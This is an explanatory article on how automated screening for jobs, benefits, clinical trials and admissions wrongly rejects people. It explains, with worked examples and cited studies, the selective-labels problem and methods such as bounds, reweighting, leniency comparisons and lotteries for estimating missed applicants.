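# AI screening for jobs, benefits, clinical trials and admissions: wrongful rejections and how to detect them

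## What is a wrongful rejection, and why does it stay out of sight?

Automated screening is the use of software to sort applicants for jobs, public benefits, clinical trials or university places into those who go forward and those who do not. The software, or screener, may apply fixed rules, a statistical model trained on past cases, or a language model that reads documents. A wrongful acceptance lets through someone unsuitable or ineligible, and somebody usually notices, for example when a new employee struggles, a student leaves after a term or an auditor finds an overpayment. A wrongful rejection turns away someone who met the stated criteria or would have succeeded if accepted. That person goes elsewhere, and the organisation seldom finds out.

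Human screeners make the same mistake, often in a hurry. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024), a study of interview decisions at a large US company, cites research in which recruiters for software engineering jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on each CV. It also cites a 2021 survey of employers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, 94% of whom used some automated tool to filter or rank candidates. The software probably does not replace a careful human reading of every application.

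### The funnel and the software in it

Most screening narrows a large group of people to a small one in stages, and the early ones use software. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes a typical hiring process in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). A person sends a CV or answers a chatbot's questions. The employer's system searches the application for certain words, skills or qualifications, then scores, ranks or filters it. High scorers may go on to an interview with the hiring manager. An application that scores below a set threshold may be rejected without any recruiter looking at it.

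*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses four years of records from a real funnel of this kind. The vendor, pymetrics, had applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and appetite for risk, scored them, and told employers whom it recommended. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions. The average position drew 2,404 applications, and pymetrics did not recommend 41.8% of them, or about a thousand people. With so many applicants, a hiring manager was unlikely to consider those people any further. A low ranking is less final when there are fewer applicants; earlier research cited in the paper found that employers short-listed between 18% and 31% of the bottom half. The pymetrics figures don't show how many of the people turned away could have done the job.

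The simplest screener is a rule filter, which compares a few recorded facts with a fixed list of requirements. Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, is getting a new one. *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over timing of new work requirements* (PBS News, 2026) reports that recipients in states that expanded the programme to additional adults must work or volunteer 80 hours a month, or attend school at least half-time. States have until June 30, 2027 to impose the rule, as News From The States (2026) reports in *States struggle to impose new Medicaid work rules*. *Trump's Medicaid Work Rules Force States To Scrap Plans and Rework Systems* (Pradhan and Liss, 2026) describes the trouble states have had preparing the computer systems that determine eligibility. A rule filter makes no predictions. This one rejects anyone with fewer than 80 recorded hours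 unless another part of the rule covers them.

Employers also use rule filters to drop applications that lack a qualification in the job advertisement. These filters check only what the application says. Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,832 job seekers by the hiring software company Greenhouse, in which 62% of the American respondents said they had tried at least one tactic to get past screening software. Of those, 40% had added skills or keywords that did not apply to them. A qualified applicant who used the wrong words can fail the same filter that these people pass.

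A trained classifier uses a pattern learned from past cases instead of a list of requirements. For each client, pymetrics used the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its own database as negative ones. The model gave each new applicant a score between 0 and 1, and in the version that Bommasani and colleagues analysed, a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend". A model built this way learns to tell current staff from applicants at large, but its training data doesn't identify people the employer rejected who would have done well. Universities can instead train a classifier on degree completion, using records of past students to estimate each new applicant's risk of not finishing. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* names this risk as an important factor in college admissions.

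The newest kind of screener is a language model that reads documents. A hospital might use one to compare doctors' notes with the entry criteria of a clinical trial, such as a diagnosis of heart failure and no kidney disease. In hiring, the recruitment platform Talenteria says on its website that it uses ChatGPT for initial candidate screening. In early 2026, Privacy International's *Humanless Resources* tested Talenteria and a competitor, Manatal, by sending identical CVs to identical job listings. Both platforms gave the same CV different scores on different attempts, and on Talenteria the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. Most wrongful rejections leave no such clue, but here an outsider can infer an error without knowing how the candidate would have done in the job, because the same CV cannot be both good enough and not good enough for it.

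### What makes a rejection wrongful

Whether a rejection was wrong depends on the criterion. Some criteria concern checkable eligibility, meaning facts that somebody could establish today from records, such as an income, a diagnosis or a number of hours worked. Others concern future success, such as whether the applicant would do the job well or finish the degree. If the applicant is rejected, that performance never happens, so there is no record of it to check. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) makes the same distinction between an outcome that exists for everyone but stays hidden for those who were not accepted, and an outcome that comes into being only on acceptance and is undefined for everyone else.

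Success can be hard to define even for the people an organisation accepts. *Artificial or intelligent*, an article on machine learning in the selection of medical students, describes what researchers in the field call the criterion problem, the lack of agreement on what a good doctor is. It adds that earlier work often relied on supervisors' ratings instead. If a medical school trained a screener on such ratings, it would treat applicants as suitable if supervisors would have rated them highly, and these may not be the applicants patients would have wanted.

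The two standards can conflict. If a job advertisement requires a degree and a filter rejects a self-taught programmer who would have excelled, the rejection was correct by the stated criteria but wrongful when judged by future success. Anyone who reports a rate of wrongful rejection has to say which standard they used.

It also matters whether the number of places is limited. Some goods are entitlements, which the organisation owes to everyone who qualifies, but others are limited in number. Suppose 300 suitable people apply for 50 places. At least 250 of them, or 83%, will be turned away whether the organisation uses software, a panel of experts or a lottery. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical paper about employers who all use the same algorithm, quotes the general point that while the number of opportunities stays constant, so should the number of people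 who receive none. A better screener can change who those people are, but it cannot reduce their number if all the places would be filled either way.

Put the two distinctions together and "wrongful" takes on a different meaning in each combination.

Medicaid has eligibility rules that can be checked, and anyone who meets them is entitled to coverage. A wrongful rejection is the refusal of someone who met the rules, and there should be none. An agency could in principle find every case, because the facts are recorded somewhere, in payroll files or college registers. Nebraska introduced the work requirement early, and Galewitz (2026), in *It’s the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid*, reports that most people losing coverage there lost it because of problems with the paperwork. In the agency's files, someone who works 100 hours a month but fails to prove it looks much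 like someone who does not work.

A clinical trial has checkable criteria but limited places. If an eligible patient is turned away because the trial is full, the patient is unlucky but no one has made an error. The rejection is wrongful if the screener misread the notes and marked the patient ineligible, because the patient then lost a fair chance at a place. Public housing assistance in the United States can go wrong in a similar way. Agencies use priority categories to ration a limited stock of vouchers, so an applicant put in the wrong category can lose a fair chance at one. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes research that found those categories to reflect a loose mix of values, including local ties and health needs.

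Most jobs and selective university courses have limited places and select people for their future success. If 300 suitable people apply for 50 places, and the screener picks 40 of them and 10 unsuitable people, 260 suitable people miss out. Any method would have turned away at least 250 of them. The other 10 missed out because of the screener's errors, but nobody can say which 10, since any of the 260 might have had those places. The error was giving places to less suitable people, and it belongs to the selection as a whole more than to any one applicant's rejection.

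The last combination, future success and an entitlement, is rare in hiring or admissions but common in the courts. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial is not limited to a fixed number of releases, and the law presumes the defendant innocent, so detention should be for those most likely to flee or commit another crime. Wrongful detention here means holding someone who would have come back to court, which a detained person has no chance to show.

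### The same data, two different screeners

The central difficulty of this subject also got its name from research on bail. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) considered algorithms that predict whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. They noted that anyone testing such an algorithm has outcomes only for defendants whom a judge released. In machine learning, a recorded outcome is called a "label", and labels are selective when a decision determines which outcomes are recorded.

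Suppose a screener passes 200 of 1,000 applicants and the organisation accepts all 200. A year later, 140 of them have succeeded and 60 have not, so the organisation knows that 70% of the people it accepted succeeded. It doesn't know how many of the 800 people it rejected would have succeeded.

Suppose that 40 of the 800 would have succeeded. Then 180 applicants were suitable, and the screener let through 140 of them. Its sensitivity, the share of suitable people it lets through, is 140/180, or 78%. If instead 240 of the 800 would have succeeded, then 380 applicants were suitable, and the screener's sensitivity is 140/380, or 37%.

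| | If 40 of the rejected would have succeeded | If 240 of the rejected would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, succeeded | 140 | 140 |
| Accepted, failed | 60 | 60 |
| Rejected, would have succeeded | 40 | 240 |
| Rejected, would have failed | 760 | 560 |
| Sensitivity | 78% | 37% |
| Miss rate | 22% | 63% |
| Error rate among rejections | 5% | 30% |

The organisation knows the numbers in the top two rows and the total of 800 rejections. These are identical in both columns, so its own records can't show which column it is in. The possible range is even wider than the two columns suggest. If none of the 800 would have succeeded, sensitivity is 100%, and if all of them would have, it is 15%. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024) make the same point about medical testing in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*. They note that, without further assumptions,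 it is possible that all the patients whom doctors did not test have the disease, or that none of them do. Statisticians can narrow the range only by adding assumptions or outside data.

The table contains two error rates that people easily confuse. The miss rate is the share of suitable people whom the screener rejects, which is 40 out of 180, or 22%, in the left-hand column. It matters to a suitable person who is thinking of applying. The error rate among rejections is the share of rejections that were wrong, which is 40 out of 800, or 5%, in the same column. A reviewer can use it to estimate how many mistakes to expect in a random sample of rejected applications.

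When there are many applicants, a low error rate among rejections can go with a very high miss rate. If 8,200 people had applied, with the same 200 going through and the same 5% error rate among the 8,000 rejections, 400 suitable people would have been rejected and 140 accepted, a miss rate of 74%. The organisation could still truthfully announce that 95% of its rejections were correct.

If the organisation had only 200 places, some misses could be unavoidable. In the right-hand column, where 380 people were suitable, even a perfect screener would have had to reject 180 of them, so only 60 of the 240 misses come from error. In the left-hand column, a perfect screener could have taken all 180 suitable people, so all 40 misses were avoidable. The organisation cannot tell which of these situations it is in either.

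The organisation can see the 60 failures and will want fewer of them. The obvious remedy is to raise the threshold. If the scores help predict who will succeed, the failure rate among accepted people then drops, and the change looks like an improvement in every report the organisation can write. But the number of suitable people it rejects stays the same or grows, because a higher threshold rejects everyone the old one did and possibly more.

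A program's misses can be counted when outcomes are recorded for everyone. The Epic Sepsis Model is a widely used program that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Liu and colleagues cite an outside evaluation in which it missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. The evaluators could calculate that miss rate because patients without an alert stayed in the hospital, where staff could still diagnose sepsis and record it. An employer has no such records for the applicants it rejected.

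Other fields studied this problem earlier under other names. Medical statisticians have studied it as verification bias since at least 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). If only some patients undergo the definitive test, estimates of how well a quicker test works can be wrong. Lenders speak of "reject inference" because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that researchers who evaluated credit algorithms only on approved applicants got a systematically misleading picture of how accurate and fair the algorithms were for all applicants. An accuracy figure for a hiring screener may be misleading in the same way if it comes only from people who got the job.

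### Why the people affected rarely point it out

Organisations mostly don't hear about wrongful rejections from the people they reject, because those people lack the means to recognise an error. Human Resources Director reports that at least four in five of the job seekers in Greenhouse's survey, across the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Australia and Germany, had received a rejection in the past year without speaking to anyone at the company. Greenhouse sells hiring software and has an interest in the subject, and a rejection without a conversation may be neither automated nor mistaken. But it gives the applicant very little information for judging whether the decision was wrong.

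Privacy International argues that candidates on such platforms cannot see which criteria the algorithm applies, how it weighs their experience, or why it turned them down. They also cannot expose a mistake by showing that a less qualified person got through, because only the organisation holds the other applications. Recruiters may know little more, since the software gives them scores with little explanation of how it calculated them.

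Some people do not know that software was involved. In the ICO's focus groups, jobseekers were not always aware of how employers use automation. The ICO also spoke to more than 30 employers, who took part voluntarily, and concluded in *Recruitment rewired* that many of those using automated recruitment were likely making decisions with no meaningful human involvement, and that employers needed to do more to inform candidates. University applicants face a similar problem with software that tries to detect AI-written essays. In *AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage*, Anderson (2026), who teaches writing to low-income applicants and those who are the first in their family to go to college, calls on admission offices to be open about their detection policies. Rights to notice and appeal are of little use to people who do not know there is anything to appeal, such as an applicant unaware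 that a detector flagged their essay.

Wrongful rejections are hardest to see in clinical trials. A patient whose notes a screener passes over has usually not applied for anything, so the hospital sends no letter and does not even record a rejection. The patient may never learn that the trial existed.

### How retraining repeats the gap

Organisations often update a trained classifier with new results, but these results cover only the people who were accepted. The classifier can learn from its wrongful acceptances, but the update leaves wrongful rejections uncorrected and may entrench them.

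De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that a model trained only on accepted people estimates a different probability from the one the organisation wants. The organisation wants P(Y=1 | X), the probability that an applicant with characteristics X will succeed (Y=1). The model estimates P(Y=1 | X, D=1), the probability of success among applicants with those characteristics whom the earlier decision-maker accepted (D=1). The two can differ if the decision-maker relied on something not in the data, such as a good impression at interview. If the decision-maker always rejected a certain kind of applicant, the model has no examples of that kind. Standard statistical corrections require everyone to have had some chance of acceptance. For people who had none, the model extrapolates from others, and nothing in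 the data shows whether it does so correctly.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining can leave a screener rejecting most suitable applicants. In their example there are, in effect, two types of applicant, and all of them would succeed. Type A makes up 90% of applicants and type B the other 10%. The screener has a single adjustable weight. At zero it accepts everyone, and at any positive value it accepts only type B. If outcomes were available for all applicants, retraining would set the weight to zero. But a screener that starts with a positive weight collects outcomes only from type B, and because they all succeed, retraining pushes the weight to its maximum. The screener keeps rejecting all of type A, while everyone it accepts succeeds. The population never changes, so the error comes entirely from the missing outcomes.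 The example is deliberately extreme and shows that this can happen, but not that it usually does.

Li and colleagues simulated different screeners on real applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of the people the company's recruiters interviewed. A conventional model, which updated itself on the results of the people it selected, would have cut that share to 4.2%. A model that gave some preference to applicants for whom its predictions were less certain, in order to learn about them, would have raised it to 24.3%. The company would have hired an estimated 27% of the people that model selected, compared with 32% of the conventional model's selections and 10% of the recruiters'.

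The exploring model selected far more people for interviews from the groups that the conventional model mostly passed over, and still did much better than the recruiters. That suggests the conventional model was missing many applicants whom the company would have wanted. The comparison does not show how much of this was due to retraining and how much to the historical data both models started from. The simulation also had selective labels, because it could update a model only with applicants whom the company had actually interviewed. Its main outcome was whether the company would have hired them, which is an imperfect measure of whether they would have been good at the job.

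## How can wrongful rejections be estimated when nobody records what the rejected would have done?

When the criterion is eligibility that can be checked, an organisation can estimate its wrongful rejections by re-examining a random sample of rejected files. When the criterion is future success, the files don't show whether rejected people would have succeeded, so every method needs a substitute for the missing outcomes. The simplest method makes no assumptions but provides very little information, and others provide more by assuming more. The last method, randomised acceptance, avoids most of the assumptions but requires accepting people the screener would have rejected.

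### Worst-case bounds

In the example of 1,000 applicants, 140 of the 200 accepted people succeeded. If m of the 800 rejected people would have succeeded, sensitivity is 140/(140 + m). Since m can be anything from 0 to 800, sensitivity is between 15% and 100%, as found earlier. These worst-case bounds cannot be wrong if the organisation recorded its own results correctly, but they are usually too wide to act on.

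A modest assumption narrows the worst-case bounds. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) sets out a general way to add one. The researcher takes the success rate of accepted people with certain recorded characteristics and states how much lower or higher the rate could be among rejected people with the same characteristics. The calculation then gives every result consistent with those limits. If the researcher allows no difference, the result is a single number. If the researcher allows a difference of any size, the result is the worst-case bounds again.

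In the example, 70% of the accepted people succeeded. If the screener is no worse than a lottery, at most 70% of the rejected would have succeeded. Then m is at most 560 and sensitivity is at least 20%, which is what a lottery for the 200 places would achieve. If the rejected were between a tenth and a half as likely to succeed as the accepted, m is between 56 and 280, and sensitivity is between 33% and 71%.

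The records cannot confirm "between a tenth and a half", and an organisation defending its screener has an interest in choosing low numbers. It may be more useful to ask how unsuitable the rejected people would have to be for a particular claim to hold. A claimed sensitivity of at least 50% holds only if m is no more than 140, which means the rejected are at most a quarter as likely to succeed as the accepted. An outsider can judge whether that is believable. Rambachan and colleagues did something similar with personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. A credit score looked more accurate for people on higher incomes than for those on lower incomes when the analysis ignored unrecorded differences between applicants with and without a loan. The researchers calculated how large those differences would have to be for the gap in accuracy to disappear.

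Researchers can sometimes use the records to answer a different question, whether another rule would be better than the existing screener, without assuming anything about how applicants were selected. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) tests whether another rule would be more accurate for each of two groups without widening the gap between their acceptance rates. The test gives the existing screener the benefit of the doubt by treating its decision as correct wherever an outcome is missing. If another rule still does better on these criteria, it is better whatever the missing outcomes are.

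In an invented example, a screener recommends rejecting 100 applicants with a certain background, but recruiters overrule it for 60 of them, and 55 of those succeed. Even if the other 40 would all have failed, accepting all 100 would have been the right decision for 55 applicants, while rejecting them all, as the screener recommended, would have been right for only 45. The organisation therefore knows that the screener is too strict with these applicants, though it still doesn't know how many of the other 40 would have succeeded.

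This requires some recorded successes and failures for every kind of applicant. If nobody ever overrules the screener, some kinds will have no recorded outcomes. The method also gives only a range for any particular screener's error rate. Liu, Molinari and Velez can get a single number only if everyone had some chance of acceptance and decision-makers did not rely on unrecorded "soft information". The same conditions determine whether retraining can be corrected.

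### Extrapolating from the people who got in

Psychologists who study hiring tests have dealt with a version of this problem since at least the 1940s, under the name of range restriction. An employer wants to know how closely test scores track job performance among all applicants. It has performance ratings only for the people it hired, whose scores bunch together near the top, and within that narrow range the correlation usually looks weaker than it is. The standard correction scales it back up. Let r be the correlation among staff, and let u be the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among staff. If the employer selected people on the test score alone, the corrected correlation is

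R = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.3 and scores twice as spread out among applicants, R is 0.53.

The formula assumes that the straight-line relationship among staff continues, with the same amount of scatter, down to scores at which the employer hired nobody. In *Inverse Propensity Weighting for evaluating employee assessments*, Bakhos, Elíasdóttir and colleagues from Amazon's hiring research group tested what happens when it does not, using simulated applicants whose performance was known whether or not they were hired. In one scenario, the test predicted performance among well-qualified people but not among poorly qualified ones, who made up most of the applicants and few of the staff. In one sample from that scenario, the correlation between test scores and performance was 0.78 among staff and 0.49 among all candidates. The traditional corrections raised the estimate, moving it further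 from the true value, and larger samples did not help.

Bakhos and colleagues recommend reweighting, in which each hired person's weight is the overall hiring rate divided by that person's estimated chance of being hired. If the employer hires 20% of applicants, a hired person with a 5% chance counts four times, because the employer turned away many others like them. The table shows the average error in the estimated correlation, with 100,000 simulated candidates in each dataset.

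| Method | Test works less well among all applicants than among staff | Test works better among all applicants than among staff |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | +0.122 | −0.151 |
| Correction for selection on the test score | +0.143 | −0.081 |
| Correction for selection on something unrecorded | +0.146 | 0.000 |
| Plain reweighting | −0.128 | −0.157 |
| Reweighting, with large weights capped and all weights rescaled | −0.008 | 0.000 |

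Plain reweighting did badly because of errors in the estimated chances of being hired, but capping and rescaling the weights removed nearly all of the bias. The test was easier than real use would be, because the simulation supplied each person's true chance of being hired with some random noise added. A real employer would have to estimate that chance from CVs and could miss whatever the CVs leave out.

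Researchers can get a count of wrongful rejections, which a correlation doesn't provide, by weighting the accepted people so that they resemble the rejected ones. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* defines the weight as how common a set of characteristics is among the rejected divided by how common it is among the accepted.

Suppose that 160 of the 200 accepted people had relevant experience, and 128 of those (80%) succeeded. Of the 40 without experience, 12 (30%) succeeded. Among the 800 rejected people, 100 had experience and 700 did not. If they would have done as well as accepted people with the same background, 80 of the 100 and 210 of the 700 would have succeeded. That makes 290 wrongful rejections and a sensitivity of 33%.

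Most of that estimate comes from 12 people. Each accepted person without experience represents 17.5 rejected ones, so one more success would raise the total by 17 or 18. The organisation may also have accepted those 40 people for a good reason missing from the database, such as a strong reference. If only 5% of the 700 rejected people without experience would have succeeded, the true number of wrongful rejections would be 115 and sensitivity would be 55%.

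Reweighting works better for human decisions than for automated ones, because humans are inconsistent enough to accept a few people of almost every kind. A program with a fixed threshold rejects everyone below it. If it had rejected every applicant without experience, no accepted applicant could stand in for the 700.

### Comparing strict and lenient screeners

Human screeners also differ from one another, and which one an applicant gets is often a matter of luck. Suppose an employer deals out applications at random to two screeners, 100 to each. The strict one interviews 10 people and the employer hires 3 of them. The lenient one interviews 20 and the employer hires 5. The two piles should contain equally good applicants on average, so the ten extra interviews produced 2 extra hires, a yield of 20%. (In a real study the piles would have to be much larger, so that chance differences between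 them even out.)

That 20% applies to the borderline applicants, whom the lenient screener would interview and the strict one would not. It is lower than the strict screener's yield of 30%, as expected if screeners can tell good applicants from bad. It also means that, of every 100 applicants, the strict screener turns away about 2 whom the employer would have hired.

*Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) describes four conditions this method requires. Applicants must be assigned to screeners at random, or as good as at random among applicants to the same office in the same period. The screeners must differ in leniency. They must affect the outcome only through their decisions, so the method would fail if the lenient screener also coached people before their interviews. Finally, the screeners must rank applicants in the same order and differ only in the cutoff they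 use, which economists call monotonicity.

Monotonicity is the hardest of these to believe. One screener may care more about grades and another about experience, or one may be better at the job. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite research on radiologists in which differences in skill accounted for about 40% of the variation in leniency. If the two screeners in the invented case would have chosen completely different people, the 20% would not be the success rate of any group of applicants.

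The method's conditions can be partly tested. If two screeners are equally lenient and rank people alike, they must choose the same people, so their results should match. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) applied a more demanding test to court data and rejected the conditions for robbery, drug selling and drug possession cases. However, a failed test doesn't show how wrong the estimate is. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also cite a study of courts in which several judges decide the same case, so researchers can compare their rankings directly. The judges often broke the monotonicity condition, but not severely enough to bias the estimates much.

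Even when all the conditions hold, the comparison gives no information about the 80 applicants in each pile whom both screeners would reject. But the lenient screener found 5 suitable people in a random pile, so the strict screener's pile should also contain at least 5. The strict screener's sensitivity can therefore be at most 3/5, or 60%, although on that screener's records alone it could have been 100%. This upper bound requires random assignment but doesn't require the screeners to agree on how they rank applicants. That is useful because Rambachan and colleagues, who build bounds of this type into their framework, consider such agreement particularly unlikely among human decision-makers. The lower bound hardly changes, because if all 80 were suitable, the pile would contain 85 suitable people and the strict screener would have found under 4% of them.

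Some researchers go further and extrapolate. As Rambachan and colleagues describe it, they follow the trend from strict judges to lenient ones and extend it to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, used the nearly random assignment of bail judges in New York City to correct algorithms for missing outcomes, which made the predictions more accurate. Extrapolating from only two screeners is risky. If every further ten interviews led to 2 more hires, the pile would contain 21 suitable people and the strict screener's sensitivity would be 14%. If the yield instead kept falling, from 3 to 2 to 1 to none, there would be only 6 and the sensitivity would be 50%. Extrapolation is safer where some decision-makers already accept nearly everyone.

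An employer that replaces fifty recruiters with one program and one threshold loses the evidence that comes from comparing lenient and strict recruiters, since every applicant now faces the same screener. It could restore the comparison by setting a lower threshold for a random half of the applications. This would be better than comparing two recruiters because the program would rank everyone in the same order, so anyone who passed the higher threshold would also pass the lower one, as monotonicity requires.

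### Filling in the missing outcomes

Another approach, imputation, fills each gap with a guess and then analyses the data as if they were complete. The crudest guess is that everyone the organisation rejected would have failed. Li and colleagues describe this as a common way to train hiring models, but declined to use it because it confuses the recruiter's decision with the quality of that decision. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, likewise advises marking an outcome as missing if the applicant never reached the stage at which it could occur. In the example of 1,000 applicants, counting all 800 rejections as failures sets m to zero, so sensitivity comes out at 100% however bad the screener is.

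A model can make better guesses by predicting how each rejected person would have done. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* shows that comparing groups requires some kind of guess. If only accepted people are counted, the screener appears to have accepted 100% of the suitable people in every group, so the gap in sensitivity between groups always appears to be zero.

Errors in the guesses can also hide a real gap. Suppose groups A and B have 500 applicants each. In both, the screener accepts 100 people, 70 of whom succeed, and rejects 400. Of those rejected, 40 in group A and 160 in group B would have succeeded, so the true sensitivity is 64% for A and 30% for B. If the model predicts that 10% of the rejected in each group would have succeeded, the estimated sensitivity is 64% for both, which is correct only for A.

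The same paper derives how the error carries over. For the share of suitable people in each group, the relationship is

estimated gap = true gap + (r₁e₁ − r₀e₀)

where r is a group's rejection rate and e is the average prediction error among its rejected members. In the invented case the true shares are 46% for B and 22% for A, a gap of 24 percentage points. For B, r is 80% and e is −30 points, which gives −24 points and cancels the gap exactly. Prediction errors therefore do most damage where the screener rejects most people. An organisation that adjusts its screener until the estimated gap closes may have changed nothing except the estimate.

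Researchers can sometimes replace the guess with evidence from elsewhere. Rambachan and colleagues give the example of mortgage lending, where records of whether someone defaulted on a credit card can stand in for whether they would have defaulted on a mortgage. This assumes that the substitute, or proxy, matches the real outcome as often among the rejected as among the accepted. Suppose a proxy is right for 90% of accepted people and indicates success for 20% of the 800 rejected ones. If it is also right for 90% of the rejected, then between 10% and 30% of them would have succeeded, or 80 to 240 people. The sensitivity is therefore between 37% and 64%.

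The resulting range is much narrower than the worst-case bounds, and its weak point is easier to discuss than the inner workings of a prediction model. But the rejection itself can change the proxy. Someone who is denied a loan may fall behind on a credit card as a result, which would make the rejection look correct.

### Letting some of the rejected through

The most direct way to find out how rejected people would have done is to accept some of them at random. Suppose the organisation in the example accepts 40 of the 800 rejected people by lottery and 6 succeed. This 15% success rate suggests that about 120 of the 800 would have succeeded and that the screener's sensitivity is 54%.

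With a sample of only 40 people, the 95% confidence interval around 15% runs from about 6% to 30%, so sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 75%. Taking 200 extra people instead of 40, with the same success rate, would narrow the sensitivity range to roughly 45% to 64%, but it would double the organisation's intake. If the number of places is fixed, each lottery place also takes a place from someone with a higher score.

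In return, the organisation can drop most of the assumptions behind the other methods. If a lottery decides who gets in, soft information cannot affect the selection. Liu, Molinari and Velez note that people with and without recorded outcomes then cannot differ systematically, once the analysis allows for the characteristics that set the odds. The odds may vary, so an organisation could give people just below the threshold a better chance than people far below it and weight the results accordingly. However, the results will cover only people who had some chance of getting in.

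The remaining problems are mostly practical. If managers know who came in by lottery, they may treat those people differently. The lottery also shows only how people do at the stage it admits them to. An employer that interviews randomly chosen applicants learns how they interview, but not how the ones it then turns down would have done the job.

Instead of choosing at random, an algorithm can favour the applicants about whom it is most uncertain. The version that Li and colleagues built, known as an upper confidence bound algorithm, scores each person as

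score = predicted chance of success + 1.96 × exploration bonus

The bonus is larger for people whose characteristics are rare in the data the model has learned from. If one applicant has a predicted chance of 20% and a bonus of 2 points, while a more unusual applicant has a predicted chance of 10% and a bonus of 15, the second goes through. As results for such applicants come in, the bonus shrinks and selection depends more on the prediction. This method gives places to the applicants the model can learn most from, so it should correct the screener faster than a lottery would. It is less useful for measuring the miss rate, because the people admitted through the bonus are not a random sample of those the screener would otherwise have rejected.

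### A test on one company's hiring records

Li and colleagues ran their simulation on 88,666 applications that the Fortune 500 company received between January 2016 and April 2019. They found no reports of any firm using an exploring algorithm in hiring, and neither of their own models decided whether a real applicant got an interview.

The company received about 200 applications per opening. Its recruiters rejected 95% of them at the CV stage, and 90% of interviews did not lead to a hire. The researchers trained a model on the outcomes of people interviewed in 2016 and 2017, then used two versions of it to select interviewees from the 39,947 applications that followed. Each version selected as many people as the recruiters had. The conventional, or supervised, version selected the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploring version added the bonus to the same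 initial predictions. Both were updated after every 100 applicants. If the exploring version selected 50 theatre graduates and the company had interviewed 5 of them, it could learn only from those 5.

The outcomes were missing for most of the people the models chose, and the researchers handled this in three ways. First, they looked only at people the company had interviewed. They built another model to imitate the recruiters' preferences, and compared which interviewees each model would place in the top half. The company had hired about 17% of those whom only the conventional model placed there, and 7% of those whom only the imitation model did. The exploring model did about as well as the conventional one. This comparison leaves out everyone the recruiters rejected, so any hopeless applicants they had already removed do not count in their favour.

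The second way was reweighting, and it produced the study's main estimates.

| | Recruiters | Conventional model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of those selected whom the company hired, or would have hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |

The demographic rows need no correction, because the company recorded these characteristics for every applicant. The figures of 32% and 27% hold only if the data include everything important that the recruiters knew. That is more plausible here than in most workplaces, because recruiters worked from standardised online forms and generally did not see even a cover letter. However, they saw some details that the researchers had simplified, such as which university an applicant attended.

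These figures imply a rough upper limit on the recruiters' sensitivity. The recruiters interviewed 2,275 people in the test period, and the company hired about 10% of them, or 230. If the company would have hired 32% of an equal number chosen by the conventional model, or about 730 people, then the recruiters must have rejected at least 500 of those people. Their sensitivity was therefore at most 31%. Many of those misses may have been unavoidable, because the company might not have had 730 jobs to fill.

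The third way compared strict and lenient recruiters. The company assigned applications to recruiters at random, and a recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency interviewed 50% more people than one at the 25th. Unlike in the invented case above, the stricter recruiters' interviewees did no better than the lenient ones'. This suggests that the recruiters had no valuable private information, which lends some support to the reweighting.

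The researchers also estimated results for borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they happened to be assigned a lenient recruiter. Among those with above-median scores from the conventional model, the company hired 8.5%, compared with 5.6% of those below the median. For the exploring model, the figures were 8.5% and 6.3%. Both differences are in the same direction as the other results, but the margins of error are wide enough that either could be due to chance. The rates are also far below 32% and 27%, although the groups are not the same, since half of all applicants score above the median and a model would interview only about one in twenty. Still, this method makes weaker assumptions and supports the models much less strongly.

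How much the exploring model learned is also unclear. Li and colleagues saw no sign of learning by either model during the 16-month test, perhaps because there were too few results to learn from. They therefore ran a simulation in which they raised the hiring rate of Black applicants until, by the end, the company would have hired all of them. The exploring model detected the change much sooner than the conventional one, which seldom selected Black applicants and so had little data on how many would be hired.

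The study defined "success" as being hired by the same company, so it counts rejecting a capable person at the CV stage as correct if the interviewers would have turned that person down, even for a bad reason. The researchers had too little data to train a model on job performance instead, because only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had a performance rating.

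## How should the cost of a wrongful rejection be weighed against that of a wrongful acceptance?

An organisation that has estimated its miss rate still has to decide whether the rate is too high. It can usually miss fewer suitable people by accepting more applicants, but some of the extra ones will be unsuitable. How many more it should accept depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

### The threshold rule

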